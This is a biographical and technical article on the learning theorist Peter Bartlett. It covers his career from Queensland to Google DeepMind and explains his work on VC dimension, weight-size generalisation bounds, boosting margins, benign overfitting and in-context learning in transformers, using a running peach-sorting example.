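# Peter L. Bartlett: Career, Research, Collaborators and Honours

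## Who is Peter Bartlett, and what did he do in Australia before 2003?

Peter L. Bartlett is an Australian researcher in statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of how well a rule learned from a sample of data predicts new data. He earned his doctorate at the University of Queensland, worked at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra from 1993 to 2003, and became a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, where he was also associate director of the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing. According to Humantic AI's career profile *Peter Bartlett*, he has also held posts at Google since 2022, most recently at Google DeepMind.

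The Australian Academy of Science describes Bartlett as a pioneer of the field and lists his analysis of "large margin classifiers" first among his contributions. That work began in Canberra in the 1990s with the question of why neural networks often predicted well even when they had far more adjustable numbers than training examples. This was unexpected under the theory of the time.

### Why theorists counted weights

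Suppose a grower wants a machine to sort peaches into ripe and unripe by their redness and firmness. She measures some peaches, tastes each one to label it, and plots them as points on a sheet of paper. The machine's rule is a straight line across the sheet, with ripe on one side and unripe on the other. The training error is the share of her labelled peaches that land on the wrong side. She wants a low error on next week's peaches. Generalisation means predicting accurately on examples not used in training.

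With three peaches, she can learn nothing from the training error. Unless the three points lie in a row, some line will match her labels, and some line would match them even if she had chosen them by coin toss. With three hundred peaches, a line that gets nearly all of them right is unlikely to have done so by luck. But if she replaces the line with a curve that can bend around every point, the curve could match three hundred coin tosses too. It will also overfit, meaning that it will fit every mistake she made in tasting, which will make its predictions worse.

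The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures how flexible a class of classifiers is. It is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines on a sheet of paper have a VC dimension of three, because they can produce all eight labellings of three well-placed points but never all sixteen labellings of four. If the four points are the corners of a square, for example, no line separates one diagonal pair from the other. A line also has three adjustable numbers, two for its direction and one for its position. In a neural network, the adjustable numbers are called weights, and training sets them.

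A network connects many such units, so that the outputs of some become the inputs of others. In *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, Baum and Haussler (1989) proved that a network of N threshold units (units that output one of two values, as the peach line does) with W weights has a VC dimension below 2W log₂(eN), where e is about 2.718. They also gave a lower bound of roughly W for fully connected networks with one hidden layer (one layer of units between the inputs and the output). Leaving out constants and logarithms, they concluded that the right number of examples is about the number of weights divided by the acceptable error. For 90 per cent accuracy that means ten examples per weight, so a network with 10,000 weights would need 100,000 examples.

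Their negative result shows that, with too few examples, any learning algorithm will do badly on *some* source of data. It does not show whether that source resembles any that practitioners would meet, and this limitation mattered later.

### Queensland

Humantic AI dates Bartlett's doctorate to 1989–1992, which fits the start of his ANU post in 1993. An academic family tree on the Chessprogramming wiki, a site about computer chess, names Tom Downs as his supervisor. The wiki is an unusual source for this, but the claim is plausible. The University of Queensland's page *Emeritus Professor Thomas Downs* lists papers on multilayer networks and boosting, and Bartlett thanked Downs in the preface to Anthony and Bartlett (1999), *Neural Network Learning*, among the people who had influenced his thinking.

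Bartlett's papers from the end of his doctorate are about how many examples learning requires. In *Learning with a Slowly Changing Distribution*, Bartlett (1992) dropped the usual assumption that training examples and future examples come from one fixed source. In the orchard example, the meaning of "ripe" stays the same while the mix of fruit changes through the season. Bartlett's upper bound on the chance of a mistake depends on the VC dimension d, the number of examples so far t, and U, the most that the probability of any set of peaches can change from one example to the next. The bound falls like d/t at first, then settles at a floor of order d^(2/3) U^(1/2). More data does not lower this floor, because the mix of fruit keeps changing, but slower drift does, and cutting U to a quarter halves it.

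He also treated the case in which the labels are partly random and their relation to the fruit can drift too. *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions*, a 1996 follow-up, worked out how much drift a learner can tolerate in both of his models. If the rule is fixed and the labels are free of noise, halving the acceptable error cuts the tolerable drift to about a quarter. In the second model, halving the acceptable excess error over the best available rule cuts it to about an eighth.

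Bartlett's other early papers strengthened the case for counting weights. Baum and Haussler had an upper bound for networks with several hidden layers but described the case as otherwise "largely open". In the three-page article *Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension Bounds for Two- and Three-Layer Networks* (1993), Bartlett proved that the VC dimension is at least proportional to the number of weights for arbitrary two-layer threshold networks and for some fully connected three-layer ones. (These layer counts include the output unit, so a two-layer network has one hidden layer.) In the standard model of learning, the number of examples needed must therefore grow at least in proportion to the number of weights. He took up deeper networks in a conference paper, *Lower Bounds on the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension of Multi-Layer Threshold Networks* (1993).

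### Canberra and the size of the weights

Bartlett worked in the Research School of Information Sciences and Engineering at ANU from 1993 to 2003, first as a fellow, then as a senior fellow and finally as a professor. Two biographies give these ranks and dates: MIT LIDS's *Peter Bartlett*, from a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and ACEMS's *Professor Peter Bartlett*, from an Australian research centre for mathematics and statistics. Neither gives the dates of his promotions, but he was still a senior fellow when his book with Martin Anthony came out in 1999, so he presumably became a professor after that. In 2001 he won the Malcolm McIntosh Prize for his work at ANU. The prime minister, John Howard (2001), announced the award in *Prime Minister's Science Prizes Reward Australian Excellence*.

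By the mid-1990s, theory no longer matched practice. People were training networks with far more weights than training examples, and these often worked. Refining the VC analysis widened the gap. Sontag, a mathematician at Rutgers University, and a co-author in Lyon proved that networks of continuous units, the kind people trained in practice, can have a VC dimension as large as the square of the number of weights. For a thousand weights, that is on the order of a million.

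Bartlett's answer was that good prediction depends much more on the size of a network's weights than on their number. He set this out in a 1996 conference paper, *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important than ...* The VC argument uses only whether each training example falls on the right side of the decision boundary. The paper starts from the margin, which is how far an example lies on the correct side. A network's raw output is a real number, and training usually pushes it towards +1 for one class and −1 for the other, so a well-trained network classifies most examples correctly with some margin. Low squared error guarantees decent margins on most of the sample. If the average squared error is 0.01, for example, at most 4 per cent of the training examples can have an output that is wrong or closer to zero than 0.5.

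Vapnik had already used the magnitude of outputs in this way for linear classifiers. To extend the idea to networks, Bartlett needed to assume that the absolute values of the weights on each unit's incoming connections add up to no more than some limit A. The number of units is not limited. A unit may have ten incoming weights of size A/10 or ten thousand of size A/10,000.

The limit helps because each unit then receives, in effect, a weighted average of the outputs below it, scaled up by at most A. Averages over huge populations can be estimated easily from small samples, which is why a poll of a thousand people works about as well in a large country as in a small one. Bartlett used a lemma of this kind, which the statistician Andrew Barron attributes to Maurey. It implies that a simple average over a few of the lower units, suitably scaled, can approximate the whole weighted sum. The number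 of units needed depends on A and the desired accuracy, but not on the network's width. A large network with small weights is therefore always close to some small network. If the training examples have large margins, replacing the large network with the small one changes few of their labels.

To make this exact, he replaced the VC dimension with the fat-shattering dimension, which requires a class of functions to label a set of points in every possible way, with each output at least a chosen gap above or below a reference level. Two-layer networks with unlimited units and limited weights have an infinite VC dimension, but their fat-shattering dimension is finite for every gap.

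The abstract has the result for a network with ℓ layers of sigmoid units, whose response is a smooth S-shaped curve. The probability of misclassifying a new example approaches an estimate computed from the training set at the rate

O( (cA)^(ℓ(ℓ+1)/2) · √((log n)/m) ),

leaving out logarithmic factors. Here m is the number of training examples, n the number of inputs and c a constant. The number of weights does not appear. With two layers the exponent is 3, and that is the case Bartlett put in the abstract of the journal version, *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks* (1998). The chance of error is at most the training-set estimate plus

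A³ √((log n)/m),

again without the logarithmic factors in A and m.

Doubling the weight limit A multiplies this added term by eight. Quadrupling the number of examples halves it, so keeping the same guarantee after doubling A takes 64 times as many examples. The number of inputs has a much smaller effect, and going from 100 to 10,000 raises the term by about 41 per cent. Adding layers makes the term more sensitive to A. With three layers the exponent on A is 6, so doubling A multiplies the term by 64, and offsetting that takes 4,096 times as many examples.

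Bartlett saw this theorem as a justification for two rules of thumb that practitioners already used. Weight decay steadily pulls every weight towards zero during training, and early stopping halts training before the weights have had time to grow.

Bartlett wrote that the result "may explain" the performance of neural networks. His caution is fair, because the theorem shows that a network will generalise if training ends with small weights and small squared error, but not that training will end that way. The theorem also assumes that future examples come from the same source as the training set, so it does not cover the drifting orchard of 1992. It does not account for networks that fit noisy labels perfectly and still predict well, a phenomenon called benign overfitting that he later studied at Berkeley.

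The bound is also very loose. For a two-layer network with 100 inputs, 10,000 examples and A equal to 10, the added term is about 21, even with every omitted constant and logarithm generously set to one. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing here, and bringing the term down to 0.1 would take about 460 million examples. The real constants make the bound looser still. Bartlett's theorem uses the fat-shattering dimension at one sixteenth of the margin, and his bound on that dimension for two-layer networks with limited weights and inputs grows as the inverse fourth power of the gap, so the factor of 16 alone multiplies the required sample by 65,536.

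A more careful proof could reduce the constants, but the approach would still not predict actual error rates. Bartlett reported a matching lower bound showing that, for the classes of functions in the paper, nobody can improve the general theorem by more than logarithmic factors. Much of the gap between the guarantee and actual error rates probably arises because the guarantee must hold for every source of data, and most real sources are easier to learn from than the worst one.

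Even the right way to measure the size of the weights stayed unsettled for decades. In *The Sample Complexity of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (2022), Vardi, Shamir and Srebro were still looking for tight bounds in the simplest case. They proved that limiting the hidden layer's spectral norm (the most it can stretch an input) is not enough in general for a guarantee that doesn't depend on the network's width, but that limiting its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared weights) is enough. The qualitative point from 1996, that the number of weights is a poor guide to how much data a network needs, has lasted.

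### Boosting

The same reasoning soon resolved a puzzle about another method, boosting, which combines many simple classifiers in a weighted vote. Boosting trains one classifier, shifts the emphasis towards the examples it got wrong, trains another, and repeats this for many rounds. In *Boosting the Margin* (1998), Schapire, Freund, Bartlett and Wee Sun Lee set out to explain why the vote kept improving when it was expected to overfit. Bartlett had co-supervised Lee's ANU thesis, *Agnostic Learning and Single Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (1996).

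In their main example they boosted decision trees on a dataset of letters. After five trees the training error was already zero, and the test error was 8.4 per cent. With a thousand trees, the combined classifier had more than two million decision nodes, and the test error had dropped to 3.1 per cent. Freund and Schapire had earlier used Baum and Haussler's methods to predict that test error would eventually rise.

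The training error could not fall below zero, but the margins could still grow. An example's margin is the weight of the votes for the correct label minus the weight of the votes for the most popular wrong one. The share of training examples with a margin below 0.5 fell from about 7.7 per cent after five rounds to zero after a hundred. Schapire and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the error on new data is at most the share of training examples with margin below any chosen threshold θ, plus a term of order √((log m · log H)/(m θ²)), where H is the number of different trees the method could have picked. This omits a further term for the confidence level. The bound does not depend on the number of trees in the vote. The proof again uses the idea of a poll. A few trees, picked at random in proportion to their votes, nearly always agree with the full vote on examples with a large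 margin. A slightly weaker version of the theorem was already a special case of Bartlett's result on networks.

Schapire and colleagues admitted that their bounds were "too loose" for quantitative prediction and claimed only to explain the shape of the curves. The statistician Leo Breiman challenged even that explanation with arc-gv, a variant of boosting that produced larger margins but did worse on test data. Researchers later reproduced his finding and traced it to arc-gv's more complex trees. This is compatible with the theorem, which accounts for the complexity of the trees through H, but it means that large margins alone do not ensure good performance on test data.

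### The book with Martin Anthony

Anthony and Bartlett collected this material in a textbook for researchers and graduate students. Anthony was Reader in Mathematics at the London School of Economics, and the two wrote parts of the book while visiting each other's institutions. They separate three questions about any learning system: whether it can represent the true relationship between patterns and labels closely enough, how much data it needs to find that relationship, and whether an algorithm can find it in reasonable time. Most of the book is about the second question.

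The book's order follows the path of Bartlett's own work. The first part covers networks with two-valued outputs and the VC dimension. The second covers real-valued outputs, margins and the fat-shattering dimension, and its section on bounds from the number of parameters comes just before one on bounds from their size. The third part covers predicting real numbers, and the last covers computation, where many of the results are negative. Given standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can always find the weights that make the fewest mistakes on the training data, even for a single threshold unit. The final chapter gives two efficient constructive methods for two-layer networks, and one of its sections uses boosting.

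The ACEMS biography uses the title printed on the book's title page, *Neural Network Learning: Theoretical Foundations*. The MIT LIDS biography uses *Learning in Neural Networks: Theoretical Foundations*, which probably comes from the library cataloguing entry on the book's copyright page, where the wording is almost the same.

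## What has he done at Berkeley and the Simons Institute?

Bartlett first worked at Berkeley in autumn 2001, as a visiting professor at its Miller Institute. He returned in 2003 as a professor of computer science and statistics. According to ACEMS, he was also a professor in mathematical sciences at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) in Brisbane from 2011 to 2017, alongside his Berkeley post.

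In August 2011 the Australian Research Council gave him a Laureate Fellowship, the first at QUT. QUT (2011) reported that it would bring nearly 2.8 million Australian dollars over five years. Bartlett said the money would "mainly support people", meaning PhD students and early-career researchers, in a field he thought Australia had neglected. He said the research would help with problems involving, for example, the human genome, investment returns and web search.

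### A substitute for counting errors

One of his much-cited results shows when a common shortcut for training classifiers works. Minimising the number of errors directly is computationally hard, so most classifiers are trained to minimise a convex substitute, a bowl-shaped loss that is high for badly misclassified examples. Boosting uses an exponential loss. Support vector machines, another family of classifiers, use the hinge loss, which falls in a straight line until the margin reaches 1 and is zero from there on. In *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (2006), Bartlett, Michael Jordan and Jon McAuliffe showed that a low convex loss guarantees few errors exactly when the loss curve has a single, downward slope at a margin of zero. The loss behind the perceptron, an early learning algorithm, has a corner there and fails, because a rule that outputs zero for every peach achieves the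 lowest possible loss without sorting any of them.

They also bounded a rule's error rate in terms of its average loss. With the hinge loss, a rule whose average loss is within 0.01 of the lowest possible has an error rate within 0.01 of the lowest possible. With squared loss, the same 0.01 guarantees only an error rate within 0.1 of the lowest possible, because the bound is a square root. "Lowest possible" means the lowest that any rule at all could achieve, so the guarantee is weak if the grower's class of rules is too narrow to come close.

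### The Simons Institute

The Simons Institute, which opened in 2012 with a $60 million grant from the Simons Foundation, brings researchers to Berkeley for semester-long programmes. Bartlett became associate director on 1 July 2017, according to the Simons Foundation's *Shafi Goldwasser Appointed Director of the Simons Institute*. He succeeded Alistair Sinclair, who had held the post since the institute's founding.

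Bartlett stepped down as associate director of the Simons Institute some time between December 2020 and May 2025. The National Institute of Statistical Sciences' *Benign Overfitting* (2020), a notice for an online talk, still listed him in that role. The University of Waterloo's *Gradient Optimization Methods* (2025) described him as a former associate director and the institute's current Machine Learning Research Director. He still held the research post in December 2025, according to Meister's *Gradient optimization methods* (2025), a notice for a lecture in Sydney. By then his Berkeley title was Professor of the Graduate School, which the university gives to retired professors who stay active.

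### Benign overfitting

In spring 2017, shortly before Bartlett took up the post, a Simons Institute programme on machine learning drew attention to a puzzling result. Researchers had corrupted many of the labels in a collection of images, then trained standard deep networks on it. The networks fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, and still did respectably on new images. According to a well-known statistics textbook, rules that fit this closely are "unlikely to predict future data well at all".

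In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) looked for the same behaviour in one of the simplest settings that could show it. Bartlett's co-authors were Philip Long at Google, Gábor Lugosi at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona, and Alexander Tsigler at Berkeley.

Suppose the grower now wants to predict a peach's sugar content from many readings of the light its skin reflects. A linear rule multiplies each reading by a weight and adds the results. If she has more readings per peach than peaches, many sets of weights will reproduce all her sugar measurements exactly, including any mistakes in them. Of these, the minimum-norm rule has the smallest sum of squared weights. It is a natural choice because gradient descent, the standard way to train networks, arrives at it when all the weights start at zero.

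A single peach can illustrate how memorising a mistake could be harmless. Suppose its sugar measurement is too high by 1, and the grower has 100 other readings from it, each +1 or −1 at random and unrelated to sugar. To fit the mistake, the minimum-norm rule gives every reading a weight of 0.01 with the same sign as the reading, so the contributions add up to exactly 1 on this peach. On any other peach, the signs no longer line up, most of the contributions cancel, and the remaining error is typically 0.1. With one reading instead of 100, the remaining error would be 1.

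Real readings vary by different amounts and tend to move together. Bartlett and his co-authors therefore worked with directions, meaning combinations of readings that are uncorrelated with one another, and ranked them by variance, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ λ₃ and so on. A mistake in the weight on a high-variance direction changes predictions a lot, while a mistake on a low-variance direction hardly matters. They then defined two effective ranks, which measure how many directions of comparable variance remain after setting aside the k largest:

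r_k = (λ_(k+1) + λ_(k+2) + …) / λ_(k+1)

R_k = (λ_(k+1) + λ_(k+2) + …)² / (λ_(k+1)² + λ_(k+2)² + …)

If 500 directions remain and all have the same variance, both ranks equal 500. If one of the 500 has far more variance than the others combined, both ranks are close to 1. Between these extremes the ranks can differ, but R_k is always at least r_k and at most the square of r_k.

The rank r_k determines where to divide the directions. Let n be the number of training examples and b a constant. The dividing point k* is the smallest k for which r_k is at least bn. The k* directions with the most variance do the predicting, and the rest absorb the noise. If the noise has variance σ², it raises the expected squared error on new data, above that of the best linear rule, by an amount within constant factors of

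σ² ( k*/n + n/R_(k*) ).

The fraction k*/n measures the usual error from estimating k* weights from n noisy examples. The grower would have about the same amount of this error if she threw away all the other directions and did not overfit. The fraction n/R_(k*) measures the error from memorising the noise, and it is small only if the remaining directions greatly outnumber the examples. Bartlett and colleagues proved a lower bound of the same form as their upper bound, so the formula also shows when overfitting does harm. If k* is comparable to n, or no dividing point exists, the extra error is at least a fixed fraction of the noise variance.

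### A worked example

Take 100 peaches and set every constant to 1. Ten directions have variance 1, and 100,000 have variance 0.0001, so the small variances add up to 10. With nothing set aside, r₀ is 20, well short of the required 100. Setting aside some of the large directions only lowers it. With all ten gone, r₁₀ jumps to 10/0.0001, or 100,000, so k* is 10. The remaining variances are equal, so R₁₀ is 100,000 as well. The cost of noise is

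10/100 + 100/100,000 = 0.1 + 0.001

times the noise variance. Memorising every error in the sugar measurements has added about 1 per cent to what the grower would have paid anyway for estimating ten weights.

Now keep only 200 of the small directions. The dividing point is still 10, but R₁₀ falls to 200 and the cost becomes

10/100 + 100/200 = 0.1 + 0.5,

about six times as much. The rule still has more weights than examples, 210 against 100, but too few spare directions to spread the noise thinly. With only 95 small directions no dividing point exists, and the extra error is at least as large as the noise variance itself. The theorem's real constants are larger than 1, so these figures show the pattern and are not predictions. If b were 3, for example, 200 small directions would already be too few.

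Spare directions also distort the rule. They absorb some of the true relationship between light and sugar, so the rule puts too little weight on the directions that matter. Suppose the true rule uses only the ten large directions, with squared weights that sum to 1. With 100,000 small directions, the 2019 upper bound on the error from this distortion is √(20/100), or about 0.45, which would be much larger than the error from noise unless the measurements were very poor. Tsigler and Bartlett sharpened the analysis a year later. The version in Bartlett's 2022 lecture slides, *Benign Overfitting in Linear and Nonlinear Settings*, gives (10/100)², or 0.01. This error depends on the total variance of the small directions, so they need to be faint as well as numerous.

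Both conditions are hard to meet when there are infinitely many directions and their variances stay fixed as the sample grows. Variances that shrink like 1/k² become small too fast to hide the noise, and those that shrink like 1/k have an infinite sum. A rate such as 1/(k log² k), in the narrow range between these, meets both conditions. The conditions are much easier to meet when the number of directions is finite but grows faster than the sample. Adding a small, equal variance to every direction is then enough, even if the original variances shrink very quickly. Bartlett and his co-authors took this to be the typical case.

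To use the theorem, the grower would also need information she does not have. Bartlett's bounds from the 1990s hold for any source of data, and she could calculate them from her training set, but the 2019 formula depends on the true variances of the directions. Bartlett and Long showed in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation* (2020) that some knowledge of this kind is necessary. They considered a broad class of error bounds for the minimum-norm rule that depend on the trained model and hold for a wide range of data sources. Each bound is too large by a constant amount for some ordinary source, so the grower cannot in general use one to show that her overfitting is benign.

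### Two research programmes

In August 2020 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Simons Foundation awarded $10 million over five years to a collaboration on the theory of deep learning. Bartlett led it, with the Berkeley statistician Bin Yu as co-principal investigator. BigDATAwire's *UC Berkeley to Lead $10M NSF/Simons Foundation Project* (2020), a reprint of the university's announcement, lists the partners as Stanford, MIT, UC Irvine, UC San Diego, the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, EPFL in Lausanne and the Hebrew University in Jerusalem. The Simons Institute was to host most of the work, including public workshops and an annual summer school.

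The grant abstract on Grantome, a database of research awards, lists three hypotheses. The first is that having many more weights than the data require makes networks easy to train. The second is that a network that fits its training data perfectly can still generalise because the training method favours simple solutions. The third is that depth lets a network build complicated functions out of simpler ones. Grantome lists this award at $2 million, presumably one part of the $10 million.

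Three members of the collaboration, Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), soon reviewed the evidence in *Deep learning* and found support for the first two hypotheses in simplified settings. They noted that none of the results they reviewed showed that extra depth helps with training or generalisation, though they thought it probably matters for what a network can express.

The grant's budget period ended on 31 August 2025. Members still met that September, and Meister's notice in December still called Bartlett the collaboration's director. The Simons Foundation's *2025 Mathematical and Scientific Foundations of Deep Learning Annual Meeting* (2025) describes some of the later work. Nathan Srebro presented a proof that a large model trained only on a smaller model's answers can become more accurate than the smaller one. In his example, both were two-layer networks whose first layer stayed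 random, and training of the larger one had to stop early.

Bartlett also became director of the Foundations of Data Science Institute in 2020. The NSF gave it $12.5 million (Conner-Simons, 2020, *Profs. Philippe Rigollet and Devavrat Shah help lead new NSF data science*). This was half of the $25 million it was putting into two such institutes over five years. Berkeley and MIT lead the institute, and Boston University's *Foundations of Data Science Institute* lists Boston, Harvard, Howard and Northeastern universities and Bryn Mawr College as the other partners. The institute's subject is broader than deep learning and includes modelling, statistical inference, efficient computation and the effects of data science on society. Bartlett had earlier been a co-investigator of a smaller Berkeley institute under the same NSF programme, and he was still directing the larger one in December 2025.

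### From linear models to neural networks

In their 2019 paper, Bartlett and his co-authors left extending the theorem to deep networks as an open problem. One possible approach was to use very wide networks, which behave almost like linear models throughout training if they start from suitable random weights. But the theorem assumes that the data are a linear mixture of independent components, which is false for the linear model that approximates such a network. Bartlett and his co-authors also called the very wide setting "somewhat unrealistic".

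Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin got further in that setting with other methods. They analysed two kinds of two-layer network that are close to linear and found that the trained rule splits into a simple part, which does the predicting, and a "spiky" part, which fits the noise and does little harm elsewhere. They also pointed to two obstacles. Wide two-layer networks that start from smaller and perhaps more realistic weights behave essentially differently. Benign overfitting also cannot occur for at least one family of smooth functions if the number of inputs stays fixed.

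In 2022, *Benign Overfitting without Linearity*, by Spencer Frei, Niladri Chatterji and Bartlett, gave a proof for networks that are far from linear. They trained a two-layer network by gradient descent on two well-separated classes, after an adversary had corrupted a constant fraction of the labels. They proved that the network fits all the labels, including the corrupted ones, and still reaches the best error rate achievable. In 2023, Frei, Gal Vardi, Bartlett and Srebro published an explanation based on margins. When the training examples are nearly at right angles to one another, a two-layer network that satisfies the conditions for the largest margin behaves almost like a plain average of the examples, so no single wrong label has much influence. Other researchers have proved versions for two-layer convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition. *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise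 Double Descent in Noisy Data*, a January 2026 paper, cites several of these results.

*Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) points out that almost all the results on networks require the number of inputs per example to be well above the number of training examples. Otherwise, the examples are unlikely to be nearly at right angles. CIFAR-10, the image collection used in the experiments that raised the puzzle, has 50,000 training pictures of only 3,072 numbers each, so there is still no theorem of this kind for the original observation.

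Even the linear case is not fully worked out. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) replaces the sum of squared weights with other measures of their size, and shows that whether overfitting is benign can depend on whether the data follow a bell curve. The 2019 formula would not reflect such a difference because it uses only variances.

Bartlett's recent work has shifted from networks that fit their training data perfectly to how training approaches that fit. At the September 2025 meeting he described results for a broad family of deep networks trained with logistic loss, a common convex substitute for the error count. As the loss approaches zero, the proportions between the weights converge to values that satisfy necessary conditions for the largest margin, the quantity he had studied in Canberra. This convergence is logarithmic, which is extremely slow. If the remaining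 gap shrinks in proportion to 1/log t after t steps, the gap at step one thousand is not halved until step one million. Real training ends long before the weights reach this limit, and Bartlett also described settings with more weights than examples in which stopping early gives better predictions than training to the limit.

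## What is his role at Google, and what has he said about relying on AI?

In July 2022 Google put Bartlett and Grace Chung, who led its Australian engineering site, in charge of Google Research Australia, a new research hub in Sydney. The hub was Google's first in the country and part of a billion-dollar investment programme.

Sources differ on who had the title of head of Google's Australian research hub. Chung (2022), in *Building Google's world-class Australian Research Hub*, announced that she and Bartlett would lead the hub and signed as its head. iTnews' *Google Research Australia hub takes shape as leaders appointed* also gives her the title, while Humantic AI and a later biography on the website of StatMathAppli, a French statistics meeting, give it to Bartlett. Google's announcement is the most direct source, and Chung was still signing as head in August 2024, in a post by Riddle,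 Efstathiou and colleagues (2024), *Google Australia and CSIRO Deepen Collaboration to Boost AI in Australian Science*. Bartlett was therefore probably joint leader without the title.

Humantic AI says he joined Google DeepMind as a principal scientist in October 2023. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023) is consistent with this, as its version of 23 October 2023 lists him at both Berkeley and Google DeepMind. The Institute of Mathematical Statistics (2025) and Meister confirm the title. Meister's notice, from December 2025, is the latest dated confirmation, so it is likely but not certain that he still held the post in 2026.

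### Generating text faster

Little is public about Bartlett's work inside Google apart from papers that list Google as his affiliation. One of these, *FutureFill* (Agarwal, Chen and colleagues, 2024), presents a method for speeding up text generation. Bartlett is one of its nine authors, seven of them at Google DeepMind.

A language model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. In a convolutional model, every output depends on weighted sums of the tokens so far, and the weight on a token depends only on how far back it is. The 10,000th sum has 10,000 terms, so the total work for L tokens grows like L². The fast Fourier transform could compute all the sums together in time proportional to L log L if all the tokens were available in advance, but during generation the later tokens do not exist yet.

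FutureFill avoids this because an existing token's contribution to any later position is already fixed. Every K tokens, the algorithm uses the fast Fourier transform to compute what all the tokens so far will contribute to the next K positions. In between, it only has to add the contributions of tokens generated since the last transform. Setting K to about √(L log L) best balances the work of the transforms against the additions between them, and reduces the total work to the order of L^(3/2) √(log L). A second version, which nests batches of different sizes, reduces the work to the order of L log² L but uses more memory.

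For 10,000 tokens, with every constant set to one and logarithms to base 2, the direct method takes 100 million operations, the first version about 3.6 million and the second about 1.8 million. Agarwal and colleagues measured a much smaller gain in practice, with speedups of up to 1.7 times on complete models of a size common in academic research. This is presumably because other parts of the network take up much of the running time.

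The method is exact, so the model's output stays the same. It also saves memory when the prompt is long. To write a 500-token summary of a 100,000-token document, the model needs a store that grows with the 500 tokens it writes rather than the full 100,500. But the method does not work for transformers, the networks behind most chatbots. In a transformer, the weight on an earlier token depends on the content of the new one, so the model can't compute it in advance.

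### How a transformer learns from its prompt

Bartlett's best-documented work on transformers since joining Google is about in-context learning, a trained model's ability to pick up a new task from examples in its input without changing its weights. Suppose the grower gives a model a list of twenty peaches, each with its light readings and sugar content, followed by the readings of one more peach. The model must use the pattern in the list to predict the last peach's sugar content. Another grower may send a list for a different variety, in which sugar content correlates with different readings, and the same weights must produce a different rule.

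Garg and colleagues (2022) had trained transformers on many random tasks of this kind and found that the models' predictions came close to those of least squares, the standard method for fitting a linear rule. Other researchers had constructed weights that would let a transformer do something similar. It was still unclear why training would produce such weights. Zhang and colleagues answered this question for a very simple transformer.

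A transformer's attention layers let each item in the input draw on the others according to how well they match. Normally, a function called softmax turns the match scores into positive shares that add up to one. Zhang and colleagues removed the softmax, kept a single layer and merged its four weight matrices into two. The input has one column per peach, with the readings at the top and the sugar content at the bottom. The last peach has a zero in place of its sugar content, and the number the model puts there is its prediction.

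Each training task has its own linear rule, with weights drawn at random from a bell curve. The readings also follow a bell curve, with the same variances and correlations in every task, and the sugar measurements are exact. Training follows gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on the average squared error over infinitely many tasks. Zhang and colleagues proved that, from a suitable random start with small enough weights, training reaches the lowest error this model can achieve, even though the error surface is not a simple bowl and the descent could in principle get stuck.

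At that point, the model's prediction for a peach with readings x is

xᵀ Γ⁻¹ · (y₁x₁ + … + y_M x_M)/M, where Γ = (1 + 1/N) Λ + (tr(Λ)/N) I.

M is the number of labelled peaches in the grower's list, with readings x₁ to x_M and sugar contents y₁ to y_M. N is the number in each training list, Λ is the table of variances and covariances of the readings, tr(Λ) is the sum of the variances, and I is the identity matrix.

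With one reading of variance 1, the model averages the products of reading and sugar over the list, divides by 1 + 2/N, where N is the length of the lists it was trained on, and multiplies by the new reading. If sugar rises by 3 for each unit of the reading, the average product settles near 3 over a long list. A model trained on lists of 20 divides this by 1.1 and so uses a slope of 2.73. Giving it a longer list does not correct the slope, because the 1.1 is built into its weights. After training on lists of 200, it would use 2.97.

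In general, the error above that of the best linear rule is at most of order 1/M + 1/N², where M is the length of the list the grower supplies and N is the length of the lists used in training. Making the grower's list ten times as long cuts the first term to a tenth, and doing the same to the training lists cuts the second to a hundredth. For ten uncorrelated readings of variance 1 and lists of 100 in both cases, Zhang and colleagues' bound is 1.1 + 0.12. Always guessing zero would give an average squared error of 10.

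### When the data change

The trained model can handle some changes in the data. If the sugar measurements are noisy, or sugar is not a linear function of the readings, its predictions are still nearly as good as those of the best linear rule, as long as both kinds of list are long enough. The last peach can also come from a different mix of fruit than the listed peaches, but only if the list is long. If the last peach is unusual in a way that did not vary among the listed peaches, the list contains no information about how that difference affects its sugar.

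The model fails when the readings in the whole list have a different spread from those in training. Suppose the grower buys a new meter that doubles every reading. The correct slope falls from 3 to 1.5, but the variance rises from 1 to 4, so the average product of reading and sugar is now 6. Least squares would divide this by the new variance, 4, and get 1.5. The trained model divides by the old variance, 1, so it gets a slope of about 6 and makes predictions four times too large.

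Zhang and colleagues then trained the same simple model on lists whose spread varied from task to task. Training again reached the lowest possible error, but the model still failed on new spreads because a single fixed correction cannot suit them all. In experiments, large transformers with the usual nonlinear parts did better, especially after training on varied spreads. The failure therefore comes partly from simplifying the model, and the theorem should not be read as a prediction about chatbots.

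The theorem's setting is also far from that of a real language model in other ways. It covers one layer, numbers in place of words, and training tasks that all have the same form, whereas the text that trains a language model isn't sorted into regression problems. But some of the simple model's behaviour matches that of full transformers. Zhang and colleagues found that, for linear tasks, many of their predictions about changes in the data agreed with Garg and colleagues' experimental results.

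*How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2023), which Bartlett co-authored, next dropped the assumption of infinitely many training tasks. It also simplified the model further, to a single adjustable matrix in place of Γ⁻¹. With 100 readings, the matrix has 10,000 entries, so from that count alone one would expect training to need at least thousands of tasks.

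Wu and colleagues showed that the requirement depends on an effective dimension, which can be far smaller than the number of entries. If all d readings are uncorrelated and vary equally, the excess error after T tasks falls roughly like d²/T, so the number of entries is about the right estimate of the requirement. If each direction in the data has half the variance of the one before, the bound is roughly (N² + log² T)/T once T is large compared with N³, and it no longer depends on the number of readings. Bartlett's 1996 theorem was a similar result about the number of weights in a network.

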